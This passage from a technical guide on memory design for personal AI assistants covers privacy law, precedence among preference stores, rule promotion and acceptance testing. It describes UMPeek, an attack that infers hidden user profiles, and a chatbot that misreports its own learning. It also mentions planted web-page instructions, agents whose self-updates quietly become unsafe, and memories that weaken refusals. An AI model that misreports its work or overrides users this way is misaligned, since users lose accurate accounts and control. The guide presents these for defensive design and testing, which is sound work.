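An email assistant could have the same problem. Suppose Marta's adapter learns an odd phrase from an old email, the assistant uses it in new drafts, and Marta sends them. If she deletes the old email and the developer retrains on her sent folder, the adapter will learn the phrase again from the new emails. Lineage helps if it records which adapter version wrote each draft, because the developer can then leave those drafts out of the training data.

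### Inferring a hidden profile from behaviour

Deleting or hiding records also doesn't keep a preference private if it still shapes the assistant's choices. Suppose a catering company asks Marta's assistant to choose a lunch menu, a dinner menu and snacks for a meeting. If the assistant avoids peanuts every time, the company can guess why without seeing her memory.

*Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) introduces UMPeek, an attack that automates this kind of inference. UMPeek looks for choices that the request left open and forms a hypothesis about each. It repeats the request to see whether the choice recurs, then selects other ordinary tasks on which competing hypotheses predict different choices. It keeps a hypothesis only if evidence supports it and none contradicts it.

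The main tests used Qwen3-14B with three memory systems and allowed at most 16 follow-up requests. UMPeek's claims about the stored information had an F1 score of 0.619, compared with 0.100 for the best of seven earlier attacks. Choosing the requests well mattered more than their number. On a smaller balanced set, UMPeek scored 0.651, while a fixed list of about as many requests scored 0.281.

Li and colleagues also tested commercial memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0, using 20 synthetic facts that each service had retained. With only three requests per fact, UMPeek averaged 0.500, compared with 0.180 for the best rival. The samples were small, and the confidence intervals overlapped on Google's service. Defences that altered individual responses left much of the information recoverable. A stricter defence that tracked earlier requests worked better but made the assistant less useful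 to its owner.

Marta could inspect her own adapter the same way. After a deletion, she or the developer could send requests that leave the relevant choice open and compare the answers with those of an unpersonalised model. A difference would show that some influence remains, but finding no difference would not prove that the influence is gone.

### When an assistant misdescribes its own learning

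An assistant can also claim to have learned something when it hasn't. *Where the Evidence Lives* (Ikeda and Ishikawa, 2026) compared what a companion chatbot called Lita said about itself with its logs, its code and the opinions of nine colleagues who had used it for a month. Lita had three memory layers: facts about each user, patterns in the user's behaviour, and a story of how Lita was changing.

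Only the first layer worked as designed. The other two were meant to merge similar observations and assign them higher confidence. But the software compared observations by splitting them into words at the spaces, and Japanese text has no spaces between words, so the merging step never ran. The layer for user patterns discarded 73.6% of its observations and never raised the confidence assigned to any of them.

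The users could not see this. They rated Lita's memory of past conversations above the midpoint of the scale and its understanding of their interests at the midpoint, but only one of the nine accepted that conversations were changing Lita. A command let them list what Lita currently stored, but not what the software had discarded. Even Ikeda and Ishikawa, who built Lita, found the fault only about four months after the deployment ended.

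Users and developers therefore can't tell whether a store works just by reading it. They also need the write log, including how many observations the system saved, merged and discarded. If Marta tells the assistant that she now prefers afternoons, the confirmation should come from software after it has changed the record, because a model can write "I'll remember that" even if nothing was saved.

### What European law requires

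The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in the European Union rights that partly match the four tests. Under Article 15, Marta can ask a company whether it processes personal data about her and get a copy. The company must also tell her why it uses the data, who receives it, how long it expects to keep it and where it got the data, if not from her. Article 16 lets her have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed. Article 17 requires the company to erase her data in certain cases, such as when it no longer needs the data, or when she withdraws her consent and it has no other legal basis for using the data. Exceptions to erasure include data needed for a legal claim.

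Personal data means any information relating to an identifiable person, so it includes a system's guess that Marta is anxious as well as her own statements. None of the three articles gives her a general right to trace each answer to a stored item, but Article 15 does require meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data-protection authorities, says in Opinion 28/2024 that authorities should not assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous. They have to judge each case, and a model counts as anonymous only if the chance of obtaining people's data from it, whether by extraction or through ordinary queries, is insignificant. The opinion also treats models designed to reproduce information about a person in their training data as containing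 personal data, such as a model trained to imitate someone's voice. An adapter trained to imitate Marta's emails looks very similar, so a developer should expect her rights to cover it. If a company trained a model unlawfully, authorities can order corrective measures, up to erasing the model.

The law doesn't specify how to show that an erasure worked. Gulati and Wunder point out that Article 17 contains no test for the influence left in a trained model. The rules may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR, including to the definition of personal data. A developer should check which amendments have become law before relying on the account above.

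## Allocating one user's preferences and testing the result

Marta can correct or erase a preference more easily if the developer knows where it is stored. The table assigns each of her eight preferences to a store, based on the seven sorting questions. The runner-up is the store to try if the first choice fails.

| Preference | Store | Reason | Runner-up | What would change the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
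| Short answers | User profile | It applies to nearly every request and fits in one line | A verifier that prefers shorter drafts | Answers stay long although the line is in the prompt |
| Peanut allergy | A memory record and a runtime policy on food orders | A mistake could put her in hospital, and software can check ingredients | A profile line | Software often fails to recognise requests that involve food |
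| Vegetarian meals this week | A memory record with an end date | It outlasts one session and then expires | A note for the current session | She renews it several times |
| Email style | Ten past emails in external memory | They are quick to try and easy to remove | A personal adapter | The drafts still don't sound like her |
| Citation format | A program as verifier, with the format in a memory record | Software can check the form exactly | The record alone | She starts using a different format for each journal |
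| Afternoon meetings | A memory record that software fetches with the calendar | It has an exception and has changed before | A profile line | The exception ends and the preference stays stable |
| Confirming purchases over 100 euros | Runtime policy | Software can check the price | A profile line, which would only be advisory | She approves almost every purchase and wants a higher limit |
| No health details beyond the allergy | A runtime policy on memory writes | A fact that the system never stored needs no deletion | An instruction to the model that writes memories | The health labels prove unreliable, so she has to approve doubtful records |

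None of the eight preferences belongs in the shared weights, because they all concern one person. The email style is the hardest to place. An adapter might imitate Marta better than ten examples do, and she can test this by picking the draft that sounds more like her from each of 20 pairs, without knowing which method produced which. If the methods were equally good, she would pick the adapter's draft in 15 or more pairs only about 2% of the time.

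The citation format needs the memory record as well as the verifier program, because the program can select a correctly formatted draft only if the model writes one. For simple errors, such as a missing comma, the program could also correct the draft.

### Two stores for the allergy

*HabitusMem* illustrates why a food order needs its own check. In its example, a user who has repeatedly rejected Penfolds wine asks for a bottle without naming a brand. Agents that receive only fragments of the user's history, such as past purchases and a negative review, order the wrong wine or none. An assistant could make the same mistake with Marta's dinner if it retrieved last year's satay order for her guests but missed the allergy record.

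Since the model can overlook even a retrieved record, the runtime policy checks every order separately:

```
applies to:           order_food, buy_item
reads:                the allergy record
peanuts listed:       hold the order, name the allergy, ask Marta
ingredients missing:  ask Marta
record unavailable:   hold all food orders
```

The rule has the system ask Marta instead of blocking the purchase because she may be buying food for somebody else. The rule reads the allergy record rather than keeping a copy, so correcting the record also corrects the check. If she deletes the record, the system should ask whether she wants to remove the check too.

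The record lets the assistant plan a suitable menu, and the rule catches an unsuitable order. The rule can't correct a wrong ingredient list, and it doesn't cover recipes that Marta cooks herself. A program that searches each draft recipe for peanuts would add some protection.

### Precedence

Marta's stores will sometimes disagree. She may ask for a detailed explanation of her rental contract although her profile calls for short answers. The system needs a fixed order of precedence:

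```
1. limits enforced by software, including the provider's
2. Marta's current request
3. notes from this session
4. memory records and the profile: narrower scope first, then later date
5. the personal adapter
```

Marta's request for detail overrides the profile line for this answer only. Enforced limits take priority over her request because the model can misread a message or follow instructions planted in a web page. If she writes "just buy it" about a 130-euro dinner, one extra confirmation takes her a few seconds.

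The verifier isn't on the list because it adds no preferences. It should score drafts against the preferences that result from the order above. Otherwise, a verifier that rewards brevity will select the shortest explanation of the contract, and its selection will be final because it runs after the model has written the drafts. The simplest remedy is to resolve conflicts before generation and give the model and the verifier the same list of active preferences.

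OpenAI's travel assistant uses a similar ranking, with the latest message first, then session notes, then long-term notes. In the published run, a user who normally prefers aisle seats asks for a window seat "this time" so they can sleep. The assistant agrees and saves a note marked "this trip only", which the later merge drops. The guide is inconsistent about when the assistant should ask a question. One list of rules recommends asking whenever memory conflicts with the current request. The prompt's instructions give the latest message priority and call for a question only if the user's intention is unclear and affects the booking. The second version is better, because a user who has just stated an exception shouldn't have to confirm it.

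*MemSlides* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies nearly the same order to an agent that makes presentations. Feedback from the current session comes first, then any template supplied for the task, then the user profile. The profile has separate sections for different purposes, such as academic and business talks. At the start of a job, the system selects the matching section and, for that presentation only, sets aside any item that conflicts with the request. Later feedback continues to apply to further revisions. If the user wants a change on every slide, software prevents the model from finishing until it has edited each slide or confirmed that the slide already complies.

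The evidence for the design is mixed. Language models rated how well the slides suited three invented users, on a scale from 0 to 10. With GLM-5, MemSlides scored 9.00 for content, compared with 6.67 for DeepPresenter, a system without a user profile. With GPT-5, the scores were 7.11 and 6.22, and DeepPresenter did slightly better on structure. On a separate five-point score for meeting constraints, MemSlides did worse than DeepPresenter with two of the three models (3.33 against 4.17 with Gemini 3.1 Pro). This could happen if the model followed the profile at the expense of the request, but the two systems differ in many other ways. Jin and colleagues give only selected examples as evidence for the session memory, so nobody has yet measured how well this order of precedence works for real users.

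### When a learned style conflicts with a requested one

An adapter has the lowest precedence, but it affects every token, so a learned style can override a request. In *Do Implicit Personalization and Explicit Styles Conflict?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite problem, which they call "personalization collapse", in which a requested style weakens the personal one.

Their system, PsPLUG, places three trained vectors before the request and leaves the base model unchanged. One vector is the same for everyone, one comes from a written profile of the user, and one comes from the request. The researchers paired each text the user wrote with one the base model wrote in a requested style, and trained the system to prefer the user's text. The table gives ROUGE-1 for paper titles with Qwen3-8B. PPlug is an earlier system that also uses learned vectors.

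| What the model used | No style requested | Concise | Warm and humorous | Elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No user data | 0.426 | 0.441 | 0.248 | 0.206 |
| Retrieval | 0.459 | 0.464 | 0.259 | 0.217 |
| Profile | 0.415 | 0.458 | 0.365 | 0.285 |
| PPlug | 0.462 | 0.471 | 0.470 | 0.322 |
| PsPLUG | 0.463 | 0.465 | 0.476 | 0.346 |

A score can fall even when the model follows the request, because the reference is the title the researcher actually wrote, and nobody had asked that researcher for humour. A humorous title should share fewer words with it. The score of the model without user data fell by 0.178, although that model had no personalisation to lose. PsPLUG's score rose slightly when the request was for warmth and humour, which could mean that it partly ignored the request.

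Song and colleagues acknowledge that word overlap doesn't separate following a style from personalisation, so they had people and GPT-5.2 Pro rate reworded tweets for both. PsPLUG received the highest ratings for following all four styles and was at or near the top for personalisation in most of them. This is better evidence that a system can combine the two, though only for short texts and four fixed styles.

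PsPLUG also lets a developer adjust the strength of personalization by multiplying the user's vector by a number α. Setting α to 0 removes the personal part, 1 leaves it unchanged and a higher value strengthens it. A developer can do the same with a LoRA by computing Wv + αBAv. If Marta asks for a formal complaint to her landlord, the software could lower α for that email. This control matters for private adapters. Song and colleagues tested OPPU only without style instructions, because they considered its adapters too closely fitted to users' past style to respond to a conflicting one. They give no measurements for that claim, so a developer should test it by requesting styles that Marta never uses.

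### Conditions for promotion

A preference can also gain influence gradually. Suppose Marta is late for a flight and writes, "Take the fastest route, even if it costs more." The assistant books a taxi and she catches her plane. If the system turns that success into a rule for all her trips, she'll pay for taxis even when she has no need to hurry, such as on a trip to the library.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that update their own memories, rules or parameters from experience. It uses a similar sentence about speed and cost to show how text gains authority as it moves from a passing remark to a stored memory, a rule or a template for purchases. The survey concludes that "Utility Does Not Authorize Promotion", meaning that one success is evidence that an update is useful but does not authorize its wider use. Marta's taxi was a good choice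 because she was late, but a system that checks only whether she was satisfied can store the choice without that reason.

The survey's framework, SAVER, describes such a change in five parts:

| Part of SAVER | What it identifies | Marta's taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Substrate | Where the influence is stored | A message, then a travel rule |
| Adaptation | What the system did to it | Generalised one instruction |
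| Violation | Which safeguard failed | The scope widened from one urgent trip to all trips |
| Exposure | Where the failure becomes visible | Taxi bookings in the following weeks |
| Response | How to contain or repair it | Remove the rule and anything derived from it |

Chen and colleagues also separate permission to store something from permission to act on it. Marta may let the assistant remember that she took a taxi without letting it book another. Chen and colleagues argue for these principles from a review of 683 papers, and no single experiment establishes them. The survey presents drift from locally successful updates as a possible mechanism and doesn't claim that usefulness and safety generally conflict.

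A personal assistant should promote a preference only if there is enough evidence for it, it has been stable for some time, the user can see its source, and the promotion can be reversed. One clear statement can be enough evidence. OpenAI's assistant promotes a preference only if the user indicates a lasting rule, with words such as "from now on". Inferred preferences need repeated evidence. The numbers below are reasonable starting points that a developer would have to adjust.

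| Promotion | Evidence and stability | What Marta sees | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session note to memory record | She calls it lasting, or repeats it in three sessions | The record and the messages behind it | Delete the record |
| Memory record to profile | It has held for two months across several kinds of task | The proposed line and its source | Restore the previous profile |
| Memory record to runtime policy | She wants the preference enforced | The rule and the past actions it would have held | Switch off the rule |
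| Example emails to adapter | Hundreds of emails, and a clear win in the blind comparison | The emails used, and drafts from both methods | Unload the adapter and return to examples |

Chen and colleagues add the condition that the system must not discard evidence against the update. If Marta chose the bus on 20 ordinary trips, the system should consider those trips along with the one taxi ride when deciding whether to make the update.

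### What each choice costs

Token prices give a rough idea of the running costs. Anthropic charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Claude Sonnet 5. Suppose that Marta sends 100 requests a day, ten of them for emails, which makes 3,000 requests in a 30-day month, and that every answer has 300 tokens. Her profile has 500 tokens and her ten example emails have 1,500. An adapter takes up 8.4 MB, as calculated for Llama-2-7B, and storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte a month. Retraining the adapter once a month takes ten minutes on a processor that costs $3 an hour.

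| Choice | Calculation | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| Profile in every prompt | 500 × 3,000 = 1.5 million input tokens | $3.00 |
| Ten emails in each email request | 1,500 × 300 = 450,000 input tokens | $0.90 |
| Storing an adapter | 0.0084 gigabytes × $0.02 | $0.0002 |
| Retraining an adapter | 1/6 hour × $3 | $0.50 |
| Eight drafts for every answer | 8 × 300 × 3,000 = 7.2 million output tokens | $72.00, compared with $9.00 for one draft |
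| Eight drafts for emails only | 8 × 300 × 300 = 720,000 output tokens | $7.20, compared with $0.90 for one draft |

Eight drafts cost far more than anything else in the table, even though the figures exclude the verifier and any charge for resending the prompt with each draft. They make sense only for emails or other answers where Marta notices the difference.

Caching can make the profile cheaper. The provider stores the processed beginning of a prompt for a short time and charges less if the next request starts with the same text. On Anthropic's price list, writing to the five-minute cache costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and reading from it costs 0.1 times that price for most models. If 80% of Marta's requests read the profile from the cache and the rest write it again, the average price is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1.25 = 0.33 times the normal one, which lowers the cost from 3 dollars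 to about 1. If fewer than about 22% of requests read it from the cache, caching costs more than it saves.

The adapter and the example emails differ in cost by 40 cents under these assumptions, which is little reason to choose one over the other. The table doesn't include the larger costs of an adapter, which come from serving, testing and replacing it.

### Acceptance tests

Before release, a developer should test the whole system, since each store can work by itself and still fail in combination. OpenAI recommends running the same tasks with and without memory. Eight tests cover the main risks:

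| Test | What the developer does | Condition for passing |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Ask which foods Marta avoids | The answer includes the allergy, and meat if the vegetarian week isn't over |
| Action | Request a picnic menu without mentioning any restriction | The menu respects both |
| Changed preference | State that meetings should move back to mornings, then schedule one | The assistant proposes a morning and keeps the Tokyo exception until Marta changes it |
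| Irrelevant request | Ask how photosynthesis works | The answer is short and mentions nothing personal |
| Another user's request | Order food from a second account | None of Marta's preferences or details appear |
| General ability and safety | Run standard tasks and harmful requests with and without her stores | Quality doesn't drop, and the assistant refuses as reliably as before |
| Deletion | Delete an invented fact, then send requests that would reveal it | The system behaves like one that never had the fact |
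| Rollback | Restore last week's stores and repeat saved requests | The earlier behaviour returns, but deleted data doesn't |

*From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) criticises existing memory benchmarks for testing mainly whether a system can find information from an earlier session. A system can pass such a test and still use an outdated preference, so a test of a changed preference has to include what the assistant does next. To test deletion, the developer also needs to check whether any stored copies remain.

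Tests should include many requests to which the user's preferences are irrelevant, because some assistants attach memories to everything. *PersistBench* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually seem to add a fixed set of memories at the start of each conversation, judging by system prompts that outsiders have extracted. It measures how these memories distort answers, from a needless mention of a memory to an answer that goes completely off course. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) uses a finer scale than pass or fail, labeling each preference by whether the assistant should ignore it, consider it or focus on it for a given task. The assistant should ignore Marta's vegetarian week when she asks about photosynthesis, consider it when planning a picnic and focus on it when she asks what to eat tonight.

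For the test with another user's request, the developer can put an invented delivery address in Marta's memory, then search the second account's answers and tool calls for it. This test matters most in systems that learn across users. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) describes a test configuration that gives the agent other people's preferences as weak hints. Its instructions put the current user's preferences first and forbid copying anyone else's address, order details or exact preferences. Those rules are advisory, so the developer should check whether the agent follows them.

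Safety tests should include accurate memories as well as false ones. Chen and colleagues cite PS-Bench, which found that accurate memories can weaken a model's safety by making a harmful request look legitimate. For example, if Marta worked in a pharmacy, a question about dangerous doses might seem like part of her job.

Passing a small number of tests is weak evidence that rare errors are absent. If the assistant mishandled the allergy in 3% of food requests, it would still pass all of 100 independent tests about 5% of the time. Ruling out an error rate of 0.3% with the same confidence takes about 1,000 error-free tests. The program that checks ingredients is easier to test because it always gives the same result for the same order.

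### Equal scores with different side effects

A task score can miss damage that isn't covered by the task description. Suppose the assistant is considering two notes about scheduling. One leads it to look for a free hour, and the other leads it to cancel Marta's dentist appointment to make room. Both get the budget meeting into the calendar at 3 p.m., so both get full marks on a test that checks only for the meeting.

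Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *DoppelVet*, found exact cases of this in a simple game. An agent had to reach a destination without disturbing some sushi. Four candidate updates to its program all earned 50 points in five moves, but two scored 50 for safety and the other two scored 0. If a rule g sees only the points and the number of moves, r, its decision about updates u and v has to be the same:

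```
r(u) = r(v)   implies   g(r(u)) = g(r(v))
```

Raising the pass mark therefore can't separate the safe updates from the harmful ones. The developer has to look at what the agent did.

DoppelVet does this before an update becomes permanent:

1. It searches for an alternative update that gets exactly the same scores but produces visibly different behaviour.
2. It runs both from the same starting point, on an isolated copy of the system.
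3. A language model compares the two records of behaviour and rates the risk of the proposed update. It does so twice, with the order reversed, because the order can influence its judgement.
4. The system accepts the update, rejects it or leaves things as they are. It also saves the earlier state, so that it can return to it if a problem appears later.

Duan and colleagues tested nine language models as judges. Comparison raised the average AUC for detecting harmful updates (1 is perfect) from 0.762 to 0.940 in the games and from 0.681 to 0.826 for customer-service agents' memories. Strong models gained less from comparison. Claude Opus 5's AUC rose from 0.994 to 0.996 in the games and from 0.895 to 0.937 in customer service.

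The benefit in actual use depended on the setting. When 464 game programs each went through ten rounds of updates, 30.39% became less safe at some point under the ordinary rule, compared with 0.43% under DoppelVet. In new customer-service conversations, the memories that DoppelVet selected led to policy violations in 34 of 176 cases, compared with 40 under the ordinary rule, a difference that could be due to chance. The method also requires a task that software can replay, so it can be used with a copy of a calendar but not with a real dinner order. Even then, the better of two updates may still be harmful.

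For Marta's assistant, the test should therefore record every change to her calendar, files, messages and spending, and compare those changes with what she asked for.

### Finding the store at fault

When a test fails, the developer can switch off one store at a time and repeat the request. Runtime policies should stay on unless the test uses a copy with no access to real shops or contacts.

| Symptom | What to check | Store at fault |
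|---|---|---|
| The assistant can't name a preference that Marta stated | Whether a record exists | External memory: the write decision if there is no record, retrieval if there is one |
| It names the preference but doesn't act on it | Whether the record was in the prompt for the failed request | Retrieval from external memory if it was absent; otherwise the shared weights, which failed to apply it |
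| It follows an outdated preference | Whether the old text is in the prompt | Memory or profile if it is; the adapter if the problem remains without that text |
| Personal details appear in unrelated answers | Where the details entered the prompt | Retrieval from external memory, or a profile line that is too broad |
| It ignores a requested style | Whether the drafts follow the style before selection | The verifier if some do; the adapter if none do until it is switched off |
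| A purchase passes without confirmation | The tool call and the log | Runtime policy: a missing tool, price or currency |
| Another user's preference appears | The scope of each record and any shared component | External memory, or an adapter or verifier that several users share |
| A deleted preference returns | The lineage of the profile, adapter and rules | Whichever store kept a derived copy |

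Personal details can appear in unrelated answers for two reasons at once. *OP-Bench* found that memory systems retrieved records even when none were relevant, and that models then gave those records too much attention. Stricter retrieval solves only the first problem. *OP-Bench* also found that memory made answers to related questions more alike, which is harder to notice because each answer looks reasonable by itself.

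A successful block can also be a sign that something needs fixing. If the allergy check stops an unsuitable order every week, it protects Marta, but the assistant keeps choosing food she can't eat. Chen and colleagues warn that counting blocked actions doesn't show whether anyone has fixed the cause. The developer should look at the log of each held order, find out whether the allergy record reached the model, and repeat the same requests after the fix.
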